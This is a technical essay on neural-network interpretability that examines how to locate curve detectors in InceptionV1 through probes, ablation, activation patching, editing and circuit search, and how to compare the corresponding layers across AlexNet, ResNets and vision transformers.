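In InceptionV1, one 16-dimensional block responded to curves at every orientation. Fel and colleagues drew curves at orientations around the full circle and split the block's output into waves that repeat once, twice, three times or more per turn. They did the same for the original response and for two artificial inputs that contained only the once-per-turn wave, one with random noise and one without.

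| Response | Once per turn | Twice | Three times | Four times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original curve response | 43.6% | 25.9% | 16.8% | 7.4% |
| Output of the block | 58.9% | 18.3% | 12.0% | 7.2% |
| Artificial, without noise | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Artificial, with noise | 65.6% | 0.04% | 0.04% | 0.04% |

(The percentages are shares of the variation in the response as the curve turns.)

The faster waves are clearly not noise, but an ordinary ring of curve detectors would also produce them. Each neuron in such a ring fires for a narrow range of orientations and stays at zero for the rest, so its response is shaped like a bump, and a bump is the sum of a slow wave and several faster ones. The artificial inputs didn't include such a ring, so the test doesn't rule out that the faster waves are just another description of narrow tuning.

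Fel and colleagues also use the twice-per-turn wave to explain why some families of curve neurons repeat after 180 degrees. This fits the idea that the echoes are responses to an edge that opposite curves share. However, the neurons with echoes are in conv2d2 and mixed3a. A block can only describe the layer it comes from, so explaining those echoes requires a block from one of those layers.

They conclude more broadly that the many curve features in a sparse autoencoder are an artefact of the method and not a property of the network. This seems right for the exact number of features, but a method that looks for blocks will also tend to find them. As Fel, Kowal and Byun write in *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, a featurizer "is a hypothesis about how a model's representations are structured".

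The argument is also less convincing for the ten neurons than for the autoencoder's features, although Fel and colleagues describe both as fragmented views of one manifold. InceptionV1 applies the ReLU to each neuron separately, and its weights connect particular early curve detectors to particular full ones. Dividing orientation into ten overlapping ranges is therefore part of how the network computes, even if the activations together form a continuous loop.

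## Curve information that is present, readable or used

The claim that mixed3b contains curves can mean three things. Information about curves may be *present* in the layer's activations, so that some calculation, however complicated, could recover it. It may be *readable*, so that a weighted sum of the activations is enough to recover it. Or it may be *used*, so that the network's output depends on it. Each claim needs a different experiment, and the experiments can point to different layers.

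### Everything is already in the pixels

Presence is the weakest claim. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, explain why with a theorem called the data processing inequality. If Z depends on X only through Y, then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

Mutual information is the amount, in bits, by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. InceptionV1 calculates its activations from the pixels by a fixed rule, so the activations in mixed3b can't contain more information about the orientation of a curve in a photograph than the pixels do. The same reasoning applies to each layer and the next, so information about the curve can't increase between the pixels and the output.

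The input image contains at least as much information about curves as any layer of the network. If mixed4a contains information about a curve, then so does every layer before it, including conv2d0, where nobody has found a curve detector. Finding this information in a layer therefore doesn't show where the network detects curves. Only its absence would be informative, for example if two different curves caused identical activations from some layer onwards.

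How easy the information is to extract changes from layer to layer. Alain and Bengio illustrate this by printing the raw bytes of a lion photograph next to the picture. The bytes contain more information, but a person can recognize the lion quickly only from the picture.

### A bend that no weighted sum can find

A network with two inputs shows how a layer can make something readable while losing information. Suppose an outline consists of two edge segments, and each tilts up (1) or down (0) from left to right. The line bends if the tilts differ. The inputs a and b feed two hidden neurons:

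h1 = relu(a + b)
h2 = relu(a + b − 1)

| a | b | Shape | h1 | h2 | h1 − 2 × h2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | straight | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | arch | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | valley | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | straight | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The last column, a weighted sum of the hidden neurons, gets all four cases right, which no weighted sum of the inputs can do. Suppose a rule reports a bend whenever w × a + v × b + c is above zero. To report the arch and the valley, w + c and v + c must both be positive, so their sum, w + v + 2c, is positive. To reject the two straight lines, c and w + v + c must both be zero or less, so their sum, also w + v + 2c, is zero or less. These requirements contradict each other, so such a rule can get at most three of the four cases right. For example, the rule a + b > 0.5 fails only when both segments tilt up.

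The hidden neurons carry less information than the inputs because an arch and a valley produce the same pair of activations. If the four cases are equally likely, the inputs carry 2 bits and the hidden neurons 1.5. The missing half bit is the direction of the bend, which was easy to read from the inputs because a − b is above 0.5 only for an arch.

Even in this tiny network, the layer that makes bends readable depends on which bends a researcher is looking for. Bends of any kind become readable in the hidden layer, while arches are already readable in the input. This difference matters for curve detectors because each one prefers a particular orientation.

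### Linear probes

In a real network nobody can list all the cases, so researchers train a classifier to look for a suitable weighted sum. Alain and Bengio call it a probe. They freeze the network, run labelled images through it, record the activations h at one layer, and fit

prediction = softmax(W × h + b)

where W and b are the probe's own weights and biases, and softmax turns the results into probabilities that add up to 1. They then test the probe on new images and repeat the process at other layers. Training the probe doesn't change the network. Alain and Bengio compare probes to thermometers placed at many points at once.

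They tried this on the image classifier ResNet-50, with the 1,000 ImageNet classes as labels. The probe was wrong 99% of the time on the raw pixels, 94% after the first block of layers, 76% after the seventh, 51% after the thirteenth and 31% after the sixteenth and last. Since no layer can add information about the class, the layers only make the existing information easier to read. The improvement is gradual, so a researcher who wanted to name the layer where ResNet-50 recognises objects would have to choose a cut-off.

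A probe for curves could use drawn curves as its examples and their orientations as its labels, but the result would depend on which drawings were used. If every curve had the same position, radius and colours, a probe on the raw pixels could use the curve itself as a template and score perfectly. The template would fail if half the drawings were photographic negatives of the others. No weighted sum of pixels can rank both a curve and its negative above a plain grey patch, because whatever the curve adds to the score, its negative subtracts. The curves would be much less readable from the pixels, although a person could see them just as well.

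Mixed3b produces 376,320 activations for each image, too many for a convenient probe. For ResNet-50, Alain and Bengio pooled each channel over all its positions. Doing the same in mixed3b would leave 480 numbers but discard the curve's location. Average pooling would also weaken the signal from a curve that activates a detector at only a few of the 784 positions.

Another problem is that curves in photographs often appear with objects such as clocks and wheels, so a probe may detect the objects instead of the curves. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, a 2026 paper on robot control models, calls a property *weakly decodable* if a probe succeeds on new examples of the kind it trained on, and *strongly decodable* if the same probe, without retraining, still succeeds after someone deliberately changes the factors that determine the property. A curve probe trained on photographs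 should therefore be tested on drawn arcs without clocks and on photographs of clocks with square rims.

### Is it the layer or the probe?

A powerful enough probe could learn to detect curves from pixels alone, given enough training, so high accuracy might reflect what the probe learned to compute rather than what the layer computes. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this problem in ELMo, a language model whose layers researchers had probed for parts of speech. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it, which it could do only by memorising the labels. They call the gap between accuracy on the real task and on the random one *selectivity*.

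| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| With one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes are about equally accurate on the real labels, but the second also does well on the random labels, which shows that it can memorise. Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang leave open which layer represents parts of speech better. Ranking layers by probe accuracy alone could be misleading for curves too.

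*Probing via Prompting* (2022) objects that control tasks assume a layer can't encode the random labels. This assumption might fail for curves. Suppose the real task is to tell upward-facing curves from downward-facing ones, and the control task gives each of 36 orientations a random label. The curve neurons in mixed3b are narrowly tuned, so a linear probe could learn much of the random assignment by giving each neuron its own weight. The control score would then be high because the layer encodes orientation in detail, and this would lower mixed3b's selectivity.

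An untrained network is a simpler control. Alain and Bengio probed a small network for handwritten digits before training it and found that its random layers cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%, mostly because of the first ReLU. Random filters followed by a ReLU can thus make a property more readable without any training. A curve probe's score in mixed3b therefore means little without subtracting the score a probe would achieve on an untrained InceptionV1.

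### Readable but unused, used but replaceable

The toy network also shows that information can be readable without being used. Suppose the sum that detects a bend, h1 − 2 × h2, is connected to an output with a weight of zero. A probe on the hidden neurons still finds every bend, but the sum has no effect on the output.

If the network instead had two copies of r and output the larger value, setting one copy to zero would change nothing in any of the four cases, because the other copy would still have the same value. Removing the copies one at a time would therefore suggest that the network used neither. But setting both to zero would make the output zero in every case, and switching on either copy for a straight line would make the output indicate a bend. Removal tests whether the network needs a component, while activation tests whether the component can affect the output. When copies are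 redundant, only activation correctly shows that the network uses a single copy.

Something similar could happen in mixed3b. Neighbouring curve neurons respond to overlapping orientations, and the double curve neurons overlap with them too, so losing 3b:379 might barely matter. The weights show that later neurons take input from the curve family, but not how much the network's classifications depend on it.

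### Removing neurons from image networks

Early ablation experiments, which removed neurons from image classifiers to see what changed, suggested that most single neurons hardly matter, and that neurons tuned to one class matter no more than the rest. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, found that a unit's importance depends on whether one measures overall accuracy or accuracy on each class. They set a unit's weights and bias to zero in an AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of place. Removing a unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23% for youth hostels and by 15% for bedrooms. Those two classes account for about half of the overall loss, which looks negligible because it is averaged over all 365 classes.

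Removing other units had effects similar to removing the bed unit. Removing a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50%, and more than half of the units in the fifth layer each lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10% when removed. Picking the worst of 365 classes for each unit exaggerates the damage somewhat, since some class will do badly by chance. But the damaged classes matched what the units responded to, while the few classes that improved slightly were unrelated, which is hard to explain by chance.

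Zhou and colleagues removed, one after another, the units whose loss most reduced accuracy on a given class. Accuracy on that class fell by about 28% after five removals and more than 40% after ten, while removing random units made almost no difference. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018), a review from the same year, is more cautious about what selectivity predicts. It reports a correlation with a magnitude of only about 0.22 between a unit's selectivity and its largest effect on any class. Some highly selective units were critical, but many were unimportant.

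Even class accuracy may be too coarse to show the effect of removing curve detectors. Zhou and colleagues suggest that units aligned with a general visual concept spread their contribution over many classes, and a curve is a very general concept. A reasonable test would remove all ten neurons together and check accuracy on clocks and wheels as well as overall accuracy. It would also measure the response of the large circle detector in mixed4a, which is close enough to the curve detectors to show an effect before it spreads out.

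Retraining a network after an ablation tests whether it can replace the removed neurons, not whether it used them. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) removed groups of neurons from ResNets according to the size of their weights, then trained the networks further. On a ten-class dataset, removing the tenth with the largest weights left accuracy at about 10%, no better than guessing, and 20 more rounds of training didn't help. When any other group was removed, the networks recovered and sometimes improved. A network that recovers has found a substitute for neurons it may well have used before.

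### Swapping activations between images

Activation patching replaces part of the activations for one image with those from another. If the output moves towards what the other image would have produced, the replaced part influences the output. In InceptionV1, every signal passes through each layer in turn, so replacing all of mixed3b's activations with those from a photograph of a clock would make the later layers behave exactly as if the network had received the clock. The same would be true at conv2d0 or mixed4e, so patching a whole layer cannot show where curves are detected. Finding that curve information is present in a layer cannot show this either, for much the same reason. Patching only the curve neurons, from an image of an arc into an image of a straight edge, would test whether those neurons influence the output.

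Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, combined patching with probes in a vision transformer. This type of network divides an image into squares and keeps a list of numbers, called a token, for each. An extra token, CLS, gathers information for the final answer. Their network had 12 layers and counted 1 to 10 black shapes on a grid without errors. They ran an image with two shapes and a copy with one shape removed through the network, and moved single tokens between the runs.

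| Tokens and layers | Can a probe read the count? | Does patching change the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Shape present in both images, middle layers | Poorly | Yes |
| Shape tokens, final layers | Over 90% accuracy | No |
| CLS, middle layers | Over 90% accuracy | No |
| CLS, final layers | Over 90% accuracy | Yes |

The result in the first row is the strangest, because the shape was in both images and swapping its token shouldn't have affected the count. The swap still changed the network's answer from 1 to 2 or from 2 to 1. By the middle layers, the token evidently contained some information about the rest of the image. That information wasn't a reliable count, though, because when the full image had three shapes, patching in one of these tokens changed the answer from 1 to 2 and never to 3.

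Huang and Chang repeated the patching on 20 pairs of images, which is reasonable for a demonstration, but they used only one trained network and very artificial pictures. They also trained their probes on only 750 images, with 768 numbers per token. A probe with so many inputs and so few examples can fit its training images by chance and then fail on new ones, so the count may be more readable in the middle layers than it appears. The evidence is stronger for the opposite mismatch in the final layers, where the probes read the count from the shapes' tokens very well but patching those tokens had no effect.

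Research on language models has found the same split between information a probe can read and information the model uses. Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, used a sparse autoencoder to break a language model's activations into features. The features that a truthfulness probe relied on overlapped by only about 12% with those that affected the model's answers. Removing features from the overlap changed up to 27% of answers, against 6% for features that only the probe used and 1% for random ones. In Chameleon-7B, a model that handles both images and text, a probe worked perfectly at every layer, but *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) found the largest causal effect at layer 5.

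Restricting a probe can narrow the gap between the information it reads and the information the model uses. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) restricted probes to the directions with the most influence on later layers. Their median accuracy dropped from 93.8% to 90.4%, but adding their directions to the activations changed the model's behaviour much more effectively. The unrestricted probes had been picking up patterns that predict the property but have little effect on the model's behaviour.

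Conversely, *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports that adding a suitable direction at an early layer can make a language model perform a task, even when nothing relevant can be read with the model's own output step until 20 or more layers later. In five of ten such cases, though, a probe with a hidden layer did find the information, so "not readable" always means not readable by a particular kind of probe.

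### Knowing where something is and changing it

If curves are in mixed3b, that seems the natural layer to edit to change how the network handles them. Researchers have tested this assumption most thoroughly on facts in language models. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) located 652 facts in GPT-J by causal tracing, a form of patching. They scrambled the subject of a sentence such as "Paris is located in", restored the original activations at a few neighbouring layers, and measured how much the probability of the right answer recovered. They then edited the weights of single layers to make the model give a false answer.

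A strong tracing effect did not predict a successful edit. At layer 6, the usual place for such edits, the correlation between the two was −0.13. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success across facts and layers, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

These percentages slightly exaggerate the weakness of tracing. The edits succeeded more than 96% of the time in every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact, and tracing never explained more than an extra 3.2% of the variation. It explained the most when the edit worked on the same scrambled sentences as the tracing. They suggest that many layers could store a fact and that some happen to. In their view, tracing is a valid method for a different question from which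 layer to edit.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, asked whether a successful edit shows that the edited location was the right one. They used probes to choose 16 of a language model's 1,024 attention heads, the components that move information between words, as the supposed site of truthfulness. A standard edit worked far better on these heads than on random ones. When they instead searched for the best possible edit at each location, random heads often did just as well. They then edited 24 heads one at a time and found five that were each enough to match retraining across the whole model, although none of the five had scored well on the probe.

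Later results on whether location matters are mixed. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compared tracing with editing success across the layers of two models that write text by filling in blanks. The two measures agreed almost perfectly in one model (a rank correlation of 0.98) but weakly in the other (0.33), where edits worked over a much wider range of layers than tracing picked out. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) retrained only the layers that patching had identified, which beat ordinary retraining in one family of language models but failed in others. This may be partly because locations aren't stable. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris to layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on how the sentence was worded.

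Agarwal, Tariq J. and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, give the clearest explanation of why intervening at the same location can have such different effects. They studied plus and minus signs that five language models got wrong in the middle of otherwise correct calculations. In all five, the last quarter of the layers usually determined the sign. Subtracting one direction from the activations there reversed 13 of 14 errors on one task in Llama-3.3-70B and almost none in Phi-4. Across all the models and tasks, the success rate ranged from 4% to 93%. In Phi-4, about 15 layers contribute to the decision, each pushing towards the same sign, which is a larger version of the redundancy created by the toy network's second copy. The winning sign also has a larger margin.

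The best way to predict whether an intervention will work seems to be to try a weaker version first. *Predictive Memory Localization* (2026) found that a small test intervention predicted the effect of larger ones well, and that knowing the location in advance added little.

Transformers add each layer's output to a running total, so a later layer can add to or overwrite what an earlier one wrote. InceptionV1 has no running total, so any redundancy would have to come from similar neurons within a layer, or from later layers that rebuild curves out of lines. In both kinds of network, though, a successful edit doesn't show where a feature is detected. An edit to InceptionV1's final layer could stop it from recognising clocks, for example, but that wouldn't mean the final layer detects curves. For an edit to count as evidence that mixed3b detects curves, a researcher would have to search just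 as hard for edits at random neurons and in neighbouring layers, and find that those work less well.

### How far to trust a circuit found by intervention

Researchers can search for a whole circuit by removing everything that a task doesn't need, instead of testing one neuron at a time. In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) do this for connections in vision transformers. They take a photograph of, say, a zebra and a copy in which another program has painted over the zebra with plausible background. They then feed each connection in turn the activations from the painted copy, and discard the connection if the network's score for "zebra" barely changes. The resulting circuits had up to ten times fewer connections than those from earlier methods. They also made a model more resistant to attacks in which someone writes a misleading word on an object, by suppressing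 the circuits behind those attacks.

The standard test for such a circuit is *faithfulness*. Żukowska and colleagues call a circuit faithful if

performance of full network − performance of circuit ≤ ε

for some small ε. This rules out a circuit that does much worse than the network but not one that does much better, and better circuits do turn up. *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* pruned AlexNet separately for each category. On its own measure, a typical circuit reached 85% of the full network's score with 5% of the connections, and peaked at 188% with 13.3%. The proposed explanation is that the full network has to use inhibition to settle conflicts between categories, which a circuit for one category can skip. If so, the circuit passes the test while leaving out part of how the network really works. For curves this would be a serious omission,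 since inhibition is probably what removes the echoes between mixed3a and mixed3b.

Circuits can also change with the images used to find them. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, address this by running a search many times, each time on a random selection of the images. They keep a neuron if it appears in more than a share τ of the runs, exclude it if it is absent from more than that share, and otherwise make no decision. With high confidence, the decisions they do make would survive any r additions, removals or replacements of images, where

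r = log(1.5 − τ) / log(p), rounded down

and p is the chance of leaving out any given image. If p is 0.9 and τ is 0.95, r is 5. If p is only 0.5, r is 0 and there is no guarantee at all. The method thus has to find nearly the same circuit from small fractions of the images before it can promise anything.

In ResNets and a vision transformer, the certified circuits were up to 56% more accurate than ordinary circuits on unusual images, with up to 41% fewer neurons. A circuit for crocodiles kept neurons for teeth and dropped one for birds. This is an improvement, but a stable circuit can still be consistently wrong. If nearly every image in a collection of curves showed a clock, neurons for clock hands would win every vote, even if five images were replaced.

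## Comparing layers between networks

Almost all published evidence about where curve detectors occur comes from InceptionV1. If other networks have them at about the same stage, their location in mixed3b may reflect something general about how networks learn to recognise images; otherwise it is specific to InceptionV1. Comparing networks requires a common definition of a curve detector and a way to decide which layers correspond, and neither is straightforward.

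### Pictures from four networks

Olah and colleagues hypothesized in 2020 that similar features and circuits form in different networks, which they called universality. They supported this with pictures of curve detectors from AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50, four image classifiers with quite different designs. They also saw a couple of low-level features recur in networks trained on photographs of places instead of ImageNet. They called this evidence anecdotal, and it concerned whether each network has these features, not how deep they are.

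They also suggested that better evidence would come from characterising several features carefully, finding the same features in many networks, and showing that the same pattern of weights connects them in each network. Similar responses aren't enough, because a fur texture detector and a dog body detector can be highly correlated and still be different features.

*Curve Detectors* describes a plan for three publications on the curve family, one each on behaviour, circuits and the comparison of models. The first two came out in 2020 and January 2021. The third doesn't seem to have appeared. None of the nine articles in Distill's index for the series compares curve detectors between networks.

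The first article reports that combing, a preference for short lines at right angles to the curve, occurs in curve detectors from many models, including some trained on photographs of places. A network could presumably detect curves without this preference, so its recurrence suggests that the networks build their curve detectors in similar ways, which the pictures alone don't show.

### 362 shapes from experiments on monkeys

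An earlier study had tested another network more systematically, though with a different definition. Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair (2018), in *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*, studied AlexNet the way neuroscientists study single neurons. Many neurons in V4, an area midway through the macaque visual system, respond to a particular curvature at a particular place on an object's outline. Pospisil and colleagues tested whether any AlexNet units do the same.

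AlexNet has five convolutional layers, Conv1 to Conv5, followed by three fully connected layers, FC6 to FC8, in which every unit takes input from the whole previous layer. FC8 has one unit for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. For each convolutional filter, Pospisil and colleagues tested only the copy at the centre of the grid, since the other copies perform the same calculation. They analysed 22,096 units in total, including those in the fully connected layers and in intermediate steps such as pooling.

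The 362 test images showed 51 simple closed shapes, drawn in white on black and rotated into up to eight orientations. Earlier experimenters had shown the same set to monkeys. The largest shape was a circle 32 pixels across.

They then fitted a model of curvature and angular position to each unit's responses. Take a point on a shape's outline with curvature c, at an angle a from the shape's centre. The model's score for that point is a product of two bell curves:

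score = exp(−(c − μc)² / 2σc²) × exp(−(a − μa)² / 2σa²)

Here μc and μa are the unit's preferred curvature and angle, and σc and σa set how quickly its response falls off on either side. Sharp outward points have a curvature near 1, and dents have negative curvature. Because the model multiplies the curvature and angle terms, a sharp point on the wrong side of the shape scores close to zero. The quality of the fit is r, the correlation between the model's predictions and the unit's responses to the 362 shapes.

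This definition is broader than that of Olah and colleagues, who don't count neurons that prefer sharp corners as curve detectors. Unit 113 in Conv2 fits the model well (r = 0.78) but prefers a sharp point at the upper left. Unit 3591 in FC7 fits about equally well and prefers a dent near the top.

The fit improved only modestly with depth, and Pospisil and colleagues found units with good fits from Conv2 to FC8. Conv1 had much worse fits than the other layers because its receptive fields are 11 pixels wide, and most of the shapes were too large for them. Its low scores are therefore weak evidence about whether it responds to curves small enough to lie within those fields.

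As a control, Pospisil and colleagues shuffled each unit's responses among the shapes. This brought r below 0.07 for 99% of units, so the model can't fit just any set of responses. In a second control, an untrained AlexNet with random weights, about 14% of units still had an r above 0.5, though none reached the top of the trained network's range. A score of 0.5 is therefore weak evidence that training produced a curvature detector, and only the higher scores are convincing.

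A unit can have a high score without being a curve detector. The FC8 unit for ping-pong balls has an r of 0.72, but it was trained to recognise ping-pong balls. Ping-pong balls are round, so it isn't surprising that the unit prefers some outlines to others.

Pospisil and colleagues checked how important outlines are to such units by comparing each unit's strongest response to a photograph with its strongest response to a shape. Among the ten best candidates in each layer, the response to photographs was about twice as strong as the response to shapes in Conv2 to Conv4, four to five times as strong in FC6 and FC7, and more than eight times as strong in FC8. Units in the later layers probably respond to several properties, including outline, texture and colour.

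### What happens when the shapes move

V4 neurons tend to keep the same shape preferences when shapes move within the receptive field. Pospisil and colleagues tested AlexNet for this property, called translation invariance, by moving the shapes sideways and comparing each unit's responses with its responses to the same shapes at the centre.

Unit 113 in Conv2 responded to different shapes when they were moved 13 pixels to the left of centre. Its overall response was still 87% of its maximum, but the correlation with its original responses was close to zero. Photographs suggest this happened because the unit responds best to lines at a particular angle, and the shapes with a point at the upper left happened to place such a line in the right spot.

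Translation invariance increased much more steeply with depth than the fit did. The typical unit was about as invariant as the typical V4 neuron, or more so, only in Conv5 and the three fully connected layers. The untrained network had far less invariance, even in its last layers, so convolution and pooling alone don't produce this much.

Finally, Pospisil and colleagues looked at which photographs most strongly activated the best candidates in each layer from Conv2 onwards. In Conv2, these photographs contained lines, textures and other patterns, whether or not they belonged to the edge of an object. From Conv3 to Conv5, many units responded to parts of outlines. One in Conv3 responded most to the lower edges of light objects, especially dog paws, and one in Conv5 responded most to the rounded tops of white dog heads. Others responded to whole circles.

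| Criterion | AlexNet layers that do well |
|---|---|
| Fit to the curvature model | Conv2 to FC8, slightly better with depth |
| Same preferences when the shape moves | Conv5 to FC8 |
| Photographs show parts of object outlines | Conv3 to Conv5 |

The answer for AlexNet therefore depends on the criterion even more than it does for InceptionV1. Translation invariance is probably too strict a criterion for a comparison with mixed3b. Neuron 3b:379 responds to pieces of curve at particular places in its receptive field, and the network detects curves elsewhere by applying the same filter at other positions, so a single copy does not have to respond the same way wherever the curve is. The photographs are a better guide, and they suggest that Conv3 is the earliest plausible counterpart of mixed3b.

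### Three ways to line up layers

Conv3 is AlexNet's third layer, while mixed3b is the fifth stage of InceptionV1. Layer numbers aren't directly comparable between networks because layers differ in how much they enlarge the receptive field. AlexNet's first filters are 11 pixels wide and move 4 pixels at a time, while InceptionV1's are 7 pixels wide and move 2 at a time. AlexNet's receptive fields therefore grow much faster, reaching 51 pixels in Conv2 and 99 in Conv3 when calculated by the same rule as InceptionV1's.

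Researchers can compare layers by their place in the sequence, by that place as a share of the whole network, or by receptive field:

| Layer | Place in sequence | Relative depth | Widest receptive field (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV1 conv2d2 | 3 | 25% | 19 |
| InceptionV1 mixed3a | 4 | 33% | 59 |
| InceptionV1 mixed3b | 5 | 42% | 91 |
| InceptionV1 mixed4a | 6 | 50% | 171 |
| AlexNet Conv2 | 2 | 29% | 51 |
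| AlexNet Conv3 | 3 | 43% | 99 |
| AlexNet Conv5 | 5 | 71% | 163 |

(Relative depth here leaves out the final classification layer, so InceptionV1 has 12 stages and AlexNet has 7.)

Matching layers by their place in the sequence pairs mixed3b with Conv5, where some units already respond to dog heads and wolf ears. Matching by either relative depth or receptive field pairs it with Conv3 instead, which agrees with the photographs. This agreement is encouraging, but it comes from only one pair of networks.

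*High-Low Frequency Detectors* makes a similar comparison across four networks, for neurons that respond to fine detail on one side and smooth areas on the other. It reports their relative depth, and their receptive fields follow from the networks' designs:

| Network | Layer | Relative depth | Receptive field (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV1 | mixed3a | 33% | 43 |
| AlexNet | Conv2D_2 (second layer) | 29% | 51 |
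| InceptionV4 | Mixed_5a | 33% | up to 55 |
| ResNetV2-50 | B2_U1_conv2 | 29% | 43 or 51, depending on the version |

The article emphasises how similar the relative depths are, but the receptive fields are similar too, so we can't tell from these four networks which of the two matters. Relative depth also depends on what counts as a layer. Mixed3a is at 33% if each named stage counts once, but at 23% if we count all 22 layers with learned weights, because every mixed layer is two layers deep. This ten-point difference is larger than the four-point spread between the networks.

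Comparing networks of very different depths would distinguish the two explanations. ResNet-18 and ResNet-152 belong to the same family but have 18 and 152 layers. If curve detectors form at about 42% of a network's depth, they should be near layer 8 in ResNet-18 and layer 64 in ResNet-152. If they form as soon as the receptive field is wide enough, they should be fairly near the start of both.

Receptive field size seems the more natural scale for comparing layers, because it relates directly to the curves a neuron can detect. However, it limits only how early a curve detector can appear, not how late, and it must be judged relative to the size of the curve. A network that receives larger copies of the same photographs needs wider receptive fields to detect the same outlines.

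### Residual networks

In a residual network, the output of a layer or block is added to its input instead of replacing it:

output = relu(input + result of the block)

InceptionV1 has to recompute a feature at every layer for later layers to use it. In a residual network, a feature stays in the running total, called the residual stream, until some block changes it.

Longon (2024), in *Interpreting the Residual Stream of ResNet18*, measured how often this happens. For each channel, Longon generated one image that strongly excites the block's input and another that strongly excites the block's own result. The mix ratio compares how strongly the two images excite the output:

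mix ratio = output for the input's image / output for the block's image

A high ratio means the old feature skips past the block, and a low one means the block overwrites it. When the ratio is near 1, the output responds to both the old feature and the block's new one. Longon found channels of all three kinds. The last block and the blocks that shrink the grid mostly overwrite the old feature, while the others vary more. In channels where the old feature skips past, the block tends to have smaller weights, so it adds little to the total.

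If one block computes a curve feature and the feature then skips past the next two, it would appear in the outputs of all three, and a survey of block outputs would count it three times. To compare such a network with InceptionV1, researchers would need to find the block that first adds the feature.

Another problem is that a single channel in ResNet18 can combine curve detectors from two depths. *Naturally Computed Scale Invariance in the Residual Stream of ResNet18* (Longon, 2025) describes a channel in block 3.1 that responds to a complex curve at two sizes. The block's input contains a detector for the smaller version, the block computes one for the larger version, and their sum responds to both. In the same block, 46 channels, or about 18%, met the criteria for this pattern. InceptionV1 also detects small curves earlier than large ones, but its detectors are in separate layers.

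The evidence for this is tentative, as Longon acknowledges. The criteria rely on optimised images, which are themselves open to doubt. Relative to removing random channels, removing these channels reduced accuracy more on enlarged photographs than on ordinary ones, but the effect was small.

Residual blocks can also work partly in parallel. If an input x passes through two blocks, f and then g, the total (leaving out the ReLUs) is

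x + f(x) + g(x + f(x))

If g's output does not depend on what f added, the last term is just g(x). If f's output would likewise not depend on what g added, swapping the blocks would leave the total unchanged. *Branch Specialization* reports that blocks in very deep residual networks such as ResNet-152 typically specialise, and suggests that the exact depth of a layer may not matter there. If that is right, a curve detector may be in one block and not the next by an accident of training. Swapping neighbouring blocks and measuring the loss of accuracy would be a simple test.

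### Vision transformers

Vision transformers also have a running total, but keep a separate one for each token, and the tokens exchange information through a step called attention. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes what the layers of three such networks contain. One network was trained on labelled photographs, one (CLIP) on captioned images, and one (DINOv2) on images alone. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on the running total at each layer, then labelled 200 features per layer by hand, about 6,600 in all.

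The study found curve detectors in the "second layer" of the first network. Each responded to curves at a particular angle, and together they covered the full circle. "Second layer" probably means layer 2, the third in order, because the study numbers its layers from 0 and its example of a curve detector is in layer 2. Its example of a line detector is in layer 1, and a more complex curve detector is in layer 3. The main examples from CLIP and DINOv2 are also in layer 3.

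The networks have 12 layers each, so layer 2, the third layer, is at a relative depth of 25%, well before mixed3b's 42%. But a transformer layer does more than a convolution, because it contains an attention step and a small network with two sets of weights. Including the step that turns patches into tokens, the first three layers contain at least seven learned steps in sequence, about as many as InceptionV1 takes to reach mixed3b, so by that count the curves don't appear especially early.

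Receptive fields don't help in comparing layers of vision transformers, because attention lets every token draw on every other, so the theoretical field covers the whole image from the first layer. In practice, early features in these networks mostly respond to patterns within a patch. One layer 0 detector of L-shaped corners fires only if the corner fits inside a single patch. Convolutional filters have a milder version of this problem because their positions overlap. Early features are therefore tied to the patch grid in a transformer, but limited to a small receptive field in a convolutional network.

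The patches also limited which curves the study tested, because the researchers drew each curve inside a single patch, which is 16 pixels wide in the first network. A curve with a radius of 60 pixels, the size that mixed3b's detectors prefer, bends by only about half a pixel over that distance. The detectors the study found must therefore respond to much tighter curves, and conv2d2, whose receptive field is 19 pixels wide, is a better match for them than mixed3b. The study's tuning plots also show only the highest activation at each angle, over all curvatures and patches, so a feature that responded to just one radius could look as good as one that responded to many.

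The researchers traced how the complex curve detector in layer 3 gets its input. Colour contrast features feed a line detector, line detectors feed a curve detector, and curves and lines together feed the complex curve detector. The researchers call this mechanistically similar to InceptionV1. The order is the same, but they averaged each feature over all the tokens, which discards position. The most convincing evidence in InceptionV1 was that the weights form an arc, and this method can't show whether anything similar happens in a transformer.

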